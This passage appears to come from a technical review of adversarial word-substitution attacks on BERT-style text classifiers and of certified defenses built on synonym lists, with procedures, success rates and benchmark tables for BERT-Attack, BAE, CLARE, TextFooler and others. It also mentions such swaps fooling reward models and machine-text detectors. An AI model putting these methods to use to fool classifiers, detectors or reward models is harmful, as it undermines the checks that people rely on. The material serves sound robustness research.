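The resulting changes can look harmless. Li, Ma and colleagues print an excerpt from a positive IMDB review in which the only change is from "highly" to "inordinately" in "I highly recommend it". The classifier calls the altered review negative. In an excerpt from a negative review, the only change is from "story" to "plot".

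### Hiding the word or leaving it visible

BERT-Attack uses masks only for the ranking and leaves the original word in the text when it collects candidates. Li, Ma and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack masked "cat", "dog" would fit just as well. With "cat" visible, BERT's prediction at that position depends on the word itself as well as its surroundings, so the candidates should stay closer to its meaning. Leaving the words visible also needs less computation, since one run of BERT gives predictions for every position, while masking requires a separate run for each. The argument is plausible, but they report no experiment that compares the two settings.

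*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) presents a similar attack, published at about the same time, that does mask the word. It takes the 50 most probable words for the masked position, then filters out those that have a different part of speech or give a sentence similarity below 0.8. BAE has no antonym dictionary, so opposites can pass the filters. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which BAE changed "this silly film" to "this wonderful film".

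Context helps with words that have several meanings. Garg and Ramakrishnan warn that for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", a synonym list may supply "broke", which is a synonym of "poor" in another sense. A masked language model uses the rest of the sentence, so it is more likely to suggest "terrible".

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents CLARE, which also masks before it predicts. The paper describes BERT-Attack as a method that masks and then fills in, but the algorithm in BERT-Attack's own paper runs BERT on the unmasked text.

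The attacks also differ in when they make their predictions, which matters for proofs about them. BERT-Attack computes all its candidates from the original text. For words that BERT does not split, the candidates at each position therefore form a substitution set S(x, i) like those in a certificate, except that the set depends on the whole text. BAE masks the text after earlier replacements have been made, so each replacement can change the candidates at later positions. Jia and colleagues had to remove this dependence on earlier replacements from the genetic attack before they could prove a theorem about its words.

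### Inserting and merging

BAE can also add words. One of its modes only replaces, another only inserts a word next to an existing one, a third chooses between the two at each position, and a fourth does both. CLARE has three operations, which it can apply at any position:

- Replace masks one word and fills the gap, for example changing "fantastic" to "amazing".
- Insert adds a mask between two words and fills it, for example changing "I recommend" to "I highly recommend".
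- Merge covers two neighbouring words with one mask and fills it with a single word, for example changing "New York" to "York". CLARE restricts this to noun phrases.

CLARE accepts every word whose probability exceeds one threshold and whose use keeps the similarity above another, so the number of candidates is not fixed. At each position, it finds the operation and word that lower the correct label's score the most. It then applies these changes, starting with the most effective, until the predicted label changes or it reaches a limit.

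Insertions and merges change the length of the text. The certified set B(x) contains only texts of the original length, so these changes fall outside it however long the synonym list is. They are also effective. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested each operation separately on AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics, against a BERT classifier without a defense:

| Operations allowed | Attack success | Words changed |
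|---|---|---|
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% |

Attack success is the share of attacked texts whose label the attack changes. When a paper reports an attack that uses several operations, only the results for replacement alone are relevant to word-substitution certificates.

BAE does not always beat a fixed synonym list when it only replaces words. Garg and Ramakrishnan compared it with TextFooler, which uses such a list, on seven datasets. BAE's replacements lowered accuracy more than TextFooler's did on all seven datasets for a convolutional network and on six for an LSTM, but TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy more on six. On IMDB, for instance, BERT's accuracy fell from 85% to 32% under TextFooler, to 46% under BAE with replacement only, and to 16% when BAE could both replace and insert at the same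 position.

Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words predicted by BERT do little to disturb a classifier built from BERT. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect the same, but their test gives weak support at most. They ran CLARE against a BERT classifier, choosing substitutes with either BERT or a compressed version of RoBERTa, a related model. The attack succeeded in 78.4% of cases with BERT's words and 79.1% with RoBERTa's, although it had to change more of the text with BERT's words (8.3% instead of 6.1%).

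### Results on undefended models

The main experiments with BERT-Attack date from 2020. The targets were BERT classifiers that Li, Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with no defense. They attacked 1,000 test texts from each collection. Each cell for an attack gives accuracy under attack, followed by the share of words changed:

| Texts | Accuracy before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
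|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% (6.1%) | 11.4% (4.4%) |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% (22.0%) | 10.6% (15.4%) |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% (12.8%) | 5.1% (4.1%) |
| Fake news articles | 97.8% | 19.3% (11.7%) | 15.5% (1.1%) |

The texts in these IMDB tests average 215 words, so 4.4% is about nine words. The news items average 43 words, so 15.4% is about seven.

BERT-Attack lowers accuracy only a little more than TextFooler does. Its clearer advantage is efficiency. On IMDB it ran the classifier 454 times and took 16 seconds per review, compared with 1,134 runs and 42 seconds for TextFooler. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues took 43 minutes per review and left accuracy at 45.7%, though Li, Ma and colleagues tried it on only 50 reviews.

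Against an older network, the fixed list did better. On IMDB, TextFooler lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3%, while BERT-Attack lowered it to 10.2%, changing about half as many words. An attacker facing an undefended classifier of this period therefore hardly needs contextual substitutes, because fixed lists already defeat it almost every time. The case for them is stronger when the list has no substitutes for a word. Li, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news item about the American government's "cybersecurity chief". TextFooler cannot change "cybersecurity" because its vectors do not include the word. CLARE's substitutes for it include "security", "surveillance" and "encryption".

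An attacker also needs access to the target model. Li, Ma and colleagues took IMDB reviews that BERT-Attack had altered to fool one model and gave them to another. The second model still classified 71% to 87% of them correctly.

### Why success rates differ between papers

The same attack can have a much lower reported success rate in another paper. Li, Ma and colleagues reported that BERT-Attack changed the label of about 89% of the AG News items that the classifier had labelled correctly. In a later comparison, Li, Zhang and colleagues reported a success rate of 63.4% for BERT-Attack on AG News, and TextFooler's fell from about 87% to 56.1%. They applied their own similarity filter to all attacks, measuring similarity over a window of 15 words around each change. They also kept the punctuation, and found that removing it makes a classifier easier to fool.

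The limits on which substitutes an attack may use can matter more than where the substitutes come from. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed CLARE's requirement that a candidate be probable in its context, the attack's success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but the altered texts became much less fluent, with nearly twice the perplexity.

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of stricter limits on TextFooler and BAE. Their limits include a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, a maximum distance of 0.5 between the vectors of the old and new word, and a ban on changing names and pronouns. They attacked an undefended BERT on 500 texts from each collection and added an attack of their own, LLM-Attack, which takes its words from a large language model. MR consists of single sentences from film reviews:

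| Attack | Success on MR | Success on IMDB | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original limits | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, strict limits | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original limits | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, strict limits | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack, strict limits | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

BAE loses a larger share of its successes than TextFooler on all three collections. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance limit. TextFooler already chooses words whose vectors are close to the original word's, while BAE chooses words without using the vectors. If they are right, many of BAE's successful substitutes are far from the original word in the vector space that defenders usually use to build their synonym lists.

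### Candidates from large language models

LLM-Attack uses ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese chatbot model, instead of a masked language model. For each important word, the attacker gives the chatbot the whole sentence and asks for 15 synonyms, ranked by how well they would preserve the sentence's meaning and grammar. The rest of the procedure resembles BERT-Attack. It ranks words by how much the score falls when an "unknown word" marker replaces them.

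Under equal limits, LLM-Attack succeeds more often than BAE but less often than TextFooler. The comparison favours TextFooler because the large model's suggestions also have to pass the distance limit. A synonym that suits the sentence never reaches the classifier if its vector is too far from the original word's. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of what a large language model could do for an attacker who dropped that limit. They also don't measure whether the model's words keep the meaning better, which is the main reason for using one.

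Attacks from 2025 tend to mix synonyms with other changes. In *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models*, Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues (2025) first have a large language model paraphrase the text. They then instruct it to produce synonyms, misspellings and extra neutral words for the parts that most affect the prediction. On two sentiment tasks, they report deceiving the target models 29% to 85% more than the best earlier methods they compared. That gain comes from all the changes together, so it does not show how much the synonyms contribute.

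Attacks also target large language models, and simple edits rarely fool the better ones. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false claims. They tried PromptAttack, in which a language model writes typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases. Its success rate was between 0% and 1.15% across five datasets, even with its quality filters switched off. Their own attack, which rewrites whole texts in response to the target's answers, succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts with GPT-4o. Unlike BERT-Attack, PromptAttack does not identify the words that most affect the classifier's output, so its failure is not good evidence that these models would resist a guided search for substitutes.

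*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) tests guided word substitution on large language models. One of its baselines simply instructs the model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning. *TF-Attack* (2024) uses ChatGPT to pick the important words, so the attacker does not have to query the target to rank them.

### Fixed lists among recent attackers

Contextual substitutes have not replaced fixed lists. Enhos and colleagues ran a modified TextFooler on film reviews to prepare a dictionary of harmful swaps in advance. One swap, from "brilliant" to "brainy", helps make a positive review look negative. Using this dictionary, their attack on a sentiment classifier succeeded 99.7% of the time and needed 27 queries on average. In 2026, *SEP-Attack*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, used a synonym set for each word and prepared its texts on substitute models, without querying the target. Singh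 and colleagues take the ten nearest GloVe neighbours within a distance of 0.5, close to the settings used in 2018.

*HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, looks up each word in counter-fitted vectors and uses BERT-Attack's method only if the word is missing there. Such an attacker would mostly use words that a long fixed list could contain, and contextual substitutes for the rest.

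Other recent work finds contextual words more effective. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a BERT-based detector of attacks on websites and tests it against TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, among others. TextFooler was the least successful, which the paper attributes to that method's nearest-neighbour search. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies swaps from a masked language model to search engines' ranking models and to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These swaps produced more readable texts than swaps based on the target model's gradients, and still fooled the models.

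Attacks that use contextual substitutes can fail even against a model without a certificate. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a greedy attack that used substitutes proposed by BERT against a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text. On 49 of 50 texts, the attack found no substitution that lowered the detector's score enough to be worth making. One explanation is that the detector relies on signs spread across the whole text rather than on a few words.

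The search may also be at fault, because a greedy attack can miss words that work only in combination. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier attacks that have access only to the target's labels, because they settle on a word at one position before moving to the next. Its method keeps returning to positions it has already changed and samples new synonyms there, favouring positions that have often been part of successful changes. It still draws those synonyms from a set for each word. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) instead criticises the candidates, because word vectors and masked language models both produce words without regard to the particular target. It trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, with rewards for results against the target.

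## How much do the two sets of words overlap, and when does the proof still apply?

Let A(x) be the set of all texts that an attack can produce from a text x. If every text in A(x) also belongs to the certified set B(x), the attack cannot change the classifier's answer on x, however well it searches. If A(x) contains texts outside B(x), the certificate does not cover those texts, and the classifier may mislabel them.

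For word substitutions, one can compare the two sets position by position. Suppose the attacker may use the words in T(x, i) at position i, including the original word, while the defender lists S(x, i). Then

A(x) ⊆ B(x) exactly when T(x, i) ⊆ S(x, i) for every position i.

One extra word at a single position breaks this condition, because the attacker can substitute it there and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

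Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy for the defender's list and for any list made by removing words from it, but not for a list that adds a word. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% accuracy on IMDB against an attacker who uses the eight listed neighbours. If the attacker may also use the ninth-nearest word, robust accuracy could be almost the same or far lower.

Even a word among the eight neighbours falls outside the certified set if the language-model filter removes it at test time. Because training used all the neighbours, the network may well be robust to such a word too, but the proof does not cover it.

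The same condition applies to Bouri and Saoud's 2025 defense and to Bouri and colleagues' 2026 defense. The 2026 paper leaves edits that change the text's length, such as deleting a word, to future work.

### Certificates for texts that someone has already altered

In an experiment, researchers compute the certificate for the original text, but a classifier in use receives only the text someone sends, which may already contain substitutions. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an altered input can have a certificate too. They write mainly about small numerical changes to inputs such as images, but the point also applies to words.

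The toy classifier from earlier, which adds up word weights, labels "fine film" positive and "passable film" negative, because "passable" has a weight of −0.6. Suppose the list for "passable" contains only "tolerable", with a weight of −0.5, and the second word can be "film" (0.1), "movie" (0.0) or "picture" (−0.2). The highest possible score is −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, so all six combinations are negative, and "passable film" gets a valid certificate even though its label is wrong.

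A certificate for the received text protects against listed substitutions if the synonym relation is symmetric. The original text then belongs to the certified set of the altered one, so the classifier must give both the same label. Ye and colleagues assume this symmetry, and their rule satisfies it because the cosine similarity of two words does not depend on their order. A rule that takes the eight nearest neighbours can violate it. "Good" may be among the eight words nearest to "decent" while eight other words are closer to "good" than "decent" is.

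Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because they show which changes cannot succeed. If a certificate covers substitutions from a synonym list, the attacker could try only words outside that list.

### Comparing the lists for one headline

How often an attacker leaves the certified set depends on how many of the attacker's words the defender lists. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) prints candidate substitutes for four words in the headline "The Race is On: Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". Each word has about 30 candidates from each of three sources: the nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, BERT's predictions with the word visible, and BERT's predictions with the word masked.

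For "sets", the neighbours include "defines", "provides" and "prescribes", but also "gambling", "toys" and "games", which belong to other uses of the word. With the word visible, BERT's candidates include "announces", "declares", "specifies" and "begins". With the word masked, they include "announced", "first", "google" and "the". These are the candidates that BERT shares with the neighbour list:

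| Word in the headline | Shared when BERT sees the word | Shared when the word is masked |
|---|---|---|
| On | around, about, in, to, for, at, onto | in, to, for |
| Private | personal, own, privately | none |
| Team | group, teams | group, computer |
| Sets | set, determines, establishes | none |

BERT's visible-word list for "sets" contains "sets" itself, which leaves 29 real replacements. Three of them, about 10%, are among the 30 neighbours. This result is for one word in one sentence. "On" has the most matches, but they are all prepositions, which attacks such as BERT-Attack usually discard as stop words.

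Certified defenses usually list eight neighbours, not 30. A list of the eight nearest words from the same vectors would contain at most three of BERT's 29 replacements for "sets", and possibly none. However, these replacements are unfiltered. An attack that filters them by similarity to the original word would discard many of the unlisted words, so a larger share of the remaining replacements could be on the list.

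Chiang and Lee's counts allow an estimate of how many of an attack's substitutions a list built from WordNet would cover. BAE replaced 2,380 words when it attacked a BERT classifier on AG News. About 2.5% of the replacements were WordNet synonyms of the original word in any of its senses. Another 7.7% were different forms of the same word, such as plurals, which a WordNet list may or may not contain. Such a list would therefore cover between about 2.5% and 10% of BAE's substitutions. It is unclear whether the original words were visible to BERT in this test, because Chiang and Lee describe BAE as leaving words visible and BERT-Attack as masking them, the reverse of what the attacks' own papers describe.

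### Words that people would choose

An attacker may also be a person, or a model that finds the words a person would choose. Research on lexical substitution, the task of replacing a word in a given sentence, offers larger samples of the substitutes people choose. In *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022) used two collections of substitutes that people wrote for marked words. SemEval 2007 has 2,010 sentences for 201 words with several meanings, and CoInCo has about 15,000 marked words from news and fiction.

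They compared several ways of proposing ten substitutes. One ranks words by how close their vectors are to that of the original word and ignores the sentence, as a fixed list does. Another uses BERT with the word visible. The figures are the average share of the human substitutes that appear among the ten proposals:

| Source of the ten words | SemEval 2007 | CoInCo |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors alone | 18.4% | 13.0% |
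| BERT, word visible | 39.7% | 28.6% |

The vectors in this test were not counter-fitted, so a defender's list might do better or worse. Still, a ten-word list that misses more than four fifths of the substitutes people write leaves a human attacker many words to choose from outside the list.

On both datasets, the vector list also lacks more than half of the human substitutes that BERT proposes. Even if BERT found every human substitute that the vectors found, it would still have found another 21% of the human substitutes on SemEval and 16% on CoInCo.

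The gap is widest where a word has several meanings. In a sentence about a "garbage can", the annotators suggested replacing "can" with "bin", "disposal" and "container". The ten nearest words in the vector space include "could", "should", "would" and "must". A certificate based on that list would cover the nonsensical "garbage should" but not "garbage bin". XLNet, another pretrained language model, had all three human answers among its top ten. For "phone", by contrast, all five annotators wrote "telephone", which the vector list contains.

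### Which share a guarantee needs

The measured overlap between two lists depends on whose words one counts. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defenses against attackers whose synonym lists the defenders did not know. The attackers used counter-fitted vectors, except for BERT-Attack, which generates its own words, and the defenders used ordinary GloVe vectors.

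They report that 69.7% of the words in the defender's list also have an entry in the attacker's. For those words, the attacker's list contains 73% of the defender's synonyms. Some of the other 27% are presumably opposites, which counter-fitting pushes away from the original word.

These figures measure how much of the defender's list the attacker has. A guarantee needs the opposite figure, the share of the attacker's words that the defender lists. With D for the defender's synonyms of a word and A for the attacker's, the two are related by

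|A ∩ D| / |A| = (|A ∩ D| / |D|) · (|D| / |A|).

Li, Xu and colleagues allow an attacker up to 50 synonyms per word. If a defender lists eight synonyms and 73% of them are also on an attacker's list of 50, the defender covers about 0.73 · 8/50 = 12% of the attacker's list. The two percentages are equal only when the lists are the same length.

The two word lists can differ greatly even when both sides use the same vectors. Suppose a defender takes the eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5, and an attacker takes the 50 nearest with a cosine similarity above 0.7, as TextFooler does. For vectors of length 1, a distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2, so 0.5 corresponds to 0.875. Every word on the defender's list is therefore also on the attacker's, but if the attacker's list has all 50 words, the defender's list covers at most 16% of it.

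A guarantee can therefore cover very little even when the figure is high in the direction that Li, Xu and colleagues report. Their figures are also for two embedding lists, so we can't infer much from them about how well either list would cover BERT's suggestions.

### What happens when several words change

Suppose the defender lists a share q of the substitutes an attacker uses, and the attacker changes m words, choosing each without regard to the others or to the defender's list. The altered text stays inside the certified set only if the list contains all m substitutes, which has a probability of qᵐ:

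| Words changed | q = 0.7 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% |
| 2 | 49% | 1% |
| 3 | 34% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 17% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 4% | 1 in a billion |

The higher value is close to the overlap that Li, Xu and colleagues found, though it is generous to treat that overlap as the share of the attacker's words that the defender lists. The lower value matches the result for the visible-word candidates for "sets". BERT-Attack changed about nine words per IMDB review on average, so even if the defender listed 70% of the attacker's words, the proof would apply to only about one altered review in 25. For the proof to apply to half of these reviews, the defender would have to list about 93% of the attacker's words.

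Real choices are not independent. If coverage varies from text to text, more texts stay inside the certified set than the formula predicts. Suppose the defender lists every substitute in half of the texts and 40% of the substitutes in the other half. Average coverage is still 70%, but with five changed words about 51% of the texts stay inside, instead of 17%. Variation within a text has the opposite effect. If one of the changed words has no listed substitute, the text leaves the certified set, however good the coverage is for the other words.

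The formula also describes an attacker who does not react to failure. On a text with a certificate, every combination of listed words fails, so a successful attack must use at least one word outside the list. An attacker who keeps searching needs to find only one text that works, and usually has many to try. If each of ten positions can keep its original word or take one of 30 candidates, three of which are on the defender's list, the attacker can produce 31¹⁰ texts, or about 8 × 10¹⁴. The certificate covers 4¹⁰ of them, or about a million.

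A text outside the certified set may still receive the right label, and a network trained to be robust to the listed substitutes may also be robust to similar unlisted ones, so these numbers don't measure success rates.

### Candidates that change during the attack

So far, the attacker's words at each position have been a fixed set T(x, i). In attacks such as BAE, this set can change after every substitution. Once "a light meal" has become "a quick meal", BERT's candidates for the last word may include "bite", even though they did not before. The reachable texts are then no longer all combinations of ten or twenty separate choices, because whether "bite" is available depends on what the attacker did to "light".

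Jia and colleagues, who removed this feature from the genetic attack, say it creates a "hard-to-define attack surface". For the usual kind of proof to cover such an attack, S(x, i) would have to contain every word that could become a candidate at position i after any sequence of earlier changes. Finding all those words could mean running the language model on every text within reach, which is the kind of exhaustive search the proof was meant to avoid. Ten positions with 30 candidates each already give hundreds of trillions of texts.

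Fixing the sets in advance also made their own tests faster, since they no longer had to recompute language-model scores in every round.

Their ban on changing a word twice also limits which words the attacker can reach. With eight neighbours per word, two changes in a row can reach up to 8 + 8 · 8 = 72 words, and only the first eight are on the list. Both rules make the certified set easy to define, but they restrict only the attacker in the experiment. Someone attacking a classifier in use can recompute candidates after every change, or change the same word twice.

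BERT-Attack keeps the same candidates throughout the attack for words that BERT does not split into subwords. These candidates still depend on the sentence, so a list based on the word alone cannot reproduce them in general.

### Words with no listed substitute

Jia and colleagues grouped words by joining chains of neighbours. Outside the one large group this produced, 79% of the words in the vocabulary had no entries in the fixed list.

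For such a word, S(x, i) contains only the word itself, so any replacement, even a perfect synonym, takes the text out of the certified set. Here q is 0 at that position, but a masked language model always generates candidate replacements.

In a typical IMDB review, more than half of the positions are of this kind. Many probably hold stop words, which most attacks don't replace, but some may hold names, technical terms and unusual adjectives that an attack could target if it ranks words by importance.

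An attacker could also replace "terrible" with a word outside the vocabulary. Jia and colleagues delete such words before passing a review to the network, so the swap would remove "terrible" from the network's input. The certificate does not cover this either, because every text in the certified set keeps a listed word at every position.

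## What happens to defended models when the attacker uses other words?

Training on a synonym list also changes how a network responds to words that aren't on the list, so some robustness may remain where the certificate no longer applies, though only experiments can show how much.

Interval bound propagation proves its result for every vector inside the box around the listed words, so the certificate also covers any unlisted word whose vector lies inside. This will rarely help. Suppose each vector has 300 numbers, and an unlisted synonym has a 99% chance of falling within the limits for each number, independently of the others. Its chance of falling inside the whole box is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

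### How defenses train on a list

Several defenses use a synonym list in training without offering a certificate. DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble) and ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), from 2020 and 2021, train a network on the convex hull of a word's listed synonyms. This is the set of all weighted averages of their vectors,

α₁φ(w₁) + α₂φ(w₂) + … + αₖφ(wₖ),

where w₁ to wₖ are the word and its synonyms, no weight α is negative, and the weights add up to 1. ASCC searches the hull for the point where the network does worst and trains on that point. DNE also trains inside the hull, and it classifies a text by combining the network's outputs for several altered copies.

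A convex hull fits the vectors more tightly than a box does. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hull is the line segment between them, which leaves out (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two corners that made the interval limits too wide in the earlier example. But methods that search the hull for the worst point can miss it, so they don't prove that a model is robust.

With eight synonyms, the hull also has at most eight dimensions in a 300-dimensional space, so an unlisted word's vector will almost never lie in it. If this training helps against unlisted words, it must be because the network is robust near the hull as well as inside it.

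FreeLB, another 2020 method, needs no list. It shifts the word vectors in a direction that increases the loss, whether or not any word has the resulting vector, and trains the network on the shifted input. Each step has the form

δ ← δ + s · g/‖g‖,

where δ is the total shift, g is the gradient of the loss and s is a fixed step length. If δ grows longer than a limit ε, often as small as 0.01, FreeLB pulls it back. Li, Xu and colleagues removed this limit and took more steps, 30 of them on AG News, so that the shift could grow much longer. They call the result FreeLB++.

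### With and without the attacker's list

In the papers that introduced SAFER, DNE and ASCC, the defenses were trained on the attacker's synonyms. Li, Xu and colleagues called this unrealistic in their 2021 benchmark of eleven defenses for BERT. They took the attackers' synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defenders' from ordinary GloVe vectors. For comparison, they also trained SAFER, DNE and ASCC with the attacker's list.

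The attacks could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item. TextBugger is a 2018 attack that, in this benchmark, also takes its words from nearest neighbours. These are the accuracies under attack on 1,000 AG News items:

| Defense | TextFooler, own list | TextFooler, attacker's list | TextBugger, own list | TextBugger, attacker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
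| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler and 23.5% under TextBugger. Under TextFooler, SAFER improved on undefended BERT by 27.5 percentage points when it used the attacker's synonym list and by 12.7 points, or 46% as much, when it used its own. The same ratio is 37% for DNE and 46% for ASCC. Under TextBugger, the ratio ranges from 25% for DNE to 65% for ASCC.

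Between a quarter and two thirds of the gain remained when the defender's list differed from the attacker's. Less would probably remain against other attackers, since the two lists in this test share many words.

Even when all three defenses had the attacker's synonym list, they classified fewer than 47% of items correctly under TextFooler, compared with at least 91% of unaltered items.

On IMDB, Ye and colleagues had certified 87.35% of the test reviews for SAFER with BERT. In the benchmark, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was only 39.5%, even though the attack could change at most 10% of the words and the certificate allows changes to all of them.

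The two numbers are compatible because TextFooler used words that SAFER's list lacked, and because Li, Xu and colleagues ran SAFER differently. They averaged the network's raw scores over 16 random copies of a review, whereas the certificate applies to a majority vote that Ye and colleagues estimated from 5,000 copies. The drop from 87% to 39.5% therefore can't be attributed to the synonym lists alone.

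### When the words come from BERT

BERT-Attack was the third attack in the benchmark, and the only one with contextual substitutes. This table gives accuracy under attack for all the defenses. "Attack's" means that the defense trains on texts that an attack has altered:

| Defense | Words used in training | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
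| No defense | – | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Added attacked texts | attack's | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | attack's | 37.5% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| DNE | own list | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | own list | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | own list | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| PGD-K | none | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | none | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
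| TA-VAT | none | 31.0% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | none | 31.8% | 42.4% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| FreeLB++ | none | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| RanMASK | none | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

PGD-K, TA-VAT and InfoBERT shift word vectors during training, much as FreeLB does. MixADA trains on blends of training texts as well as attacked texts. RanMASK hides random words, and its certificate doesn't require a synonym list.

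Every defense did better than undefended BERT in every column, so some robustness always carried over. The three methods with their own synonym lists did not generally lose more to substitutes generated by BERT than to substitutes from a fixed list other than their own. On AG News, DNE's lead over undefended BERT was 9.6 points under TextFooler and 15.2 under BERT-Attack, while SAFER's was 12.7 and 12.1. Only ASCC's lead shrank noticeably, from 9.1 points to 5.5.

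The ranking of defenses changes a good deal between attacks, though. On AG News, FreeLB++ led by almost 13 points under TextFooler but came seventh of the eleven defenses under BERT-Attack, where RanMASK was first. Removing FreeLB's limit on the shift seems to help mainly against TextFooler. In a separate test on AG News, Li, Xu and colleagues raised the limit from 0.01 to 1, which has the same effect as removing it. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 45.8%, but under BERT-Attack it fell from 43.6% to 42.5%. The same change to PGD-K, however, helped against both attacks.

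On IMDB, FreeLB++ stayed first under BERT-Attack, but it led SAFER by only 1.4 points. With 1,000 test texts, sampling error can move each figure by about three points, so this lead doesn't support the paper's claim of a "large margin" under all attackers.

BERT-Attack was also weaker in the benchmark than in its own paper, lowering undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News to 27.2% rather than 10.6%. One likely reason is the similarity threshold of 0.84 that Li, Xu and colleagues imposed on all attacks. Without it, the defended models would probably score lower too.

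The benchmark includes no networks trained with interval bounds, because all its models are BERT classifiers. Its only certified defenses are SAFER and RanMASK.

### Votes that hide the scores

SAFER is easier to attack with averaged scores, which Li, Xu and colleagues used, than with the majority vote in its original design, because a greedy attack skips a word if no substitute lowers the correct label's score.

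Suppose a defense classifies 100 random copies of a news item, and a substitute lowers the average score for the correct label from 0.97 to 0.90. An attacker who sees the average knows that the substitute helps and keeps it. But if all 100 copies still receive the correct label, the vote stays at 100 to 0, and an attacker who sees only the vote drops a word that could have been the first step of a successful attack.

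The effect on accuracy under TextFooler is large, as these results for AG News show:

| Defense | Scores averaged | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of the words | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 90% of the words | 37.9% | 47.9% |

For SAFER, switching to a vote raised accuracy by 47 points, about three times as much as knowing the attacker's list. With averaged scores, the version of RanMASK in the second row was barely better than undefended BERT at 19.1%, but with a vote it appeared to be one of the strongest defenses available. The network is the same in both columns, and averages and votes usually pick the same label, so most of the altered texts that fool the averaged version would presumably also fool the voting one if the attacker could find them.

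Li, Xu and colleagues think comparing voting defenses with others may be unfair, and they recommend averaging in future tests. Voting makes real attackers' work harder because it gives them less information, but they can get around this by preparing altered texts on another model or by using a search that needs only the final label.

The benchmark also limits queries to 50 times the number of words in the text, which allows about 2,200 for an average AG News item and 10,400 for an average IMDB review. The greedy attacks used far fewer on average, at most 662 on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB, so the limit probably affected few of them. It matters more for slower searches such as the genetic attack and PSO. Li, Xu and colleagues left these out after preliminary tests because they took very long and did poorly under the limit. The figures in both tables are upper bounds on robust accuracy and would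 likely fall if the attacker had more time.

### Changing only the source of the words

TextFooler and BERT-Attack differ in more than where they get their substitutes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the word source. Yoo and Qi (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, where they built two attacks that both rank words by the gradient of the loss and apply the same filters. A2T takes its substitutes from the nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, and A2T-MLM takes them from BERT's predictions.

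The researchers used each attack to train classifiers. Each classifier made one pass through the ordinary training texts, then three more passes. Before each of these three, the attack altered training texts until its successful examples equaled 20% of the training data. The classifier then trained on the original and altered texts together.

The table shows how often each attack changed the label for BERT classifiers, so lower figures mean more robustness. SNLI, like MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another:

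| Substitutes in training | Substitutes in the attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | neighbours | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| neighbours | neighbours | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| BERT's | neighbours | 34.5% | 18.9% | 21.0% | 47.2% |
| none | BERT's | 76.6% | 37.7% | 47.1% | 77.9% |
| neighbours | BERT's | 61.7% | 33.2% | 42.5% | 76.7% |
| BERT's | BERT's | 48.3% | 24.7% | 27.9% | 37.1% |

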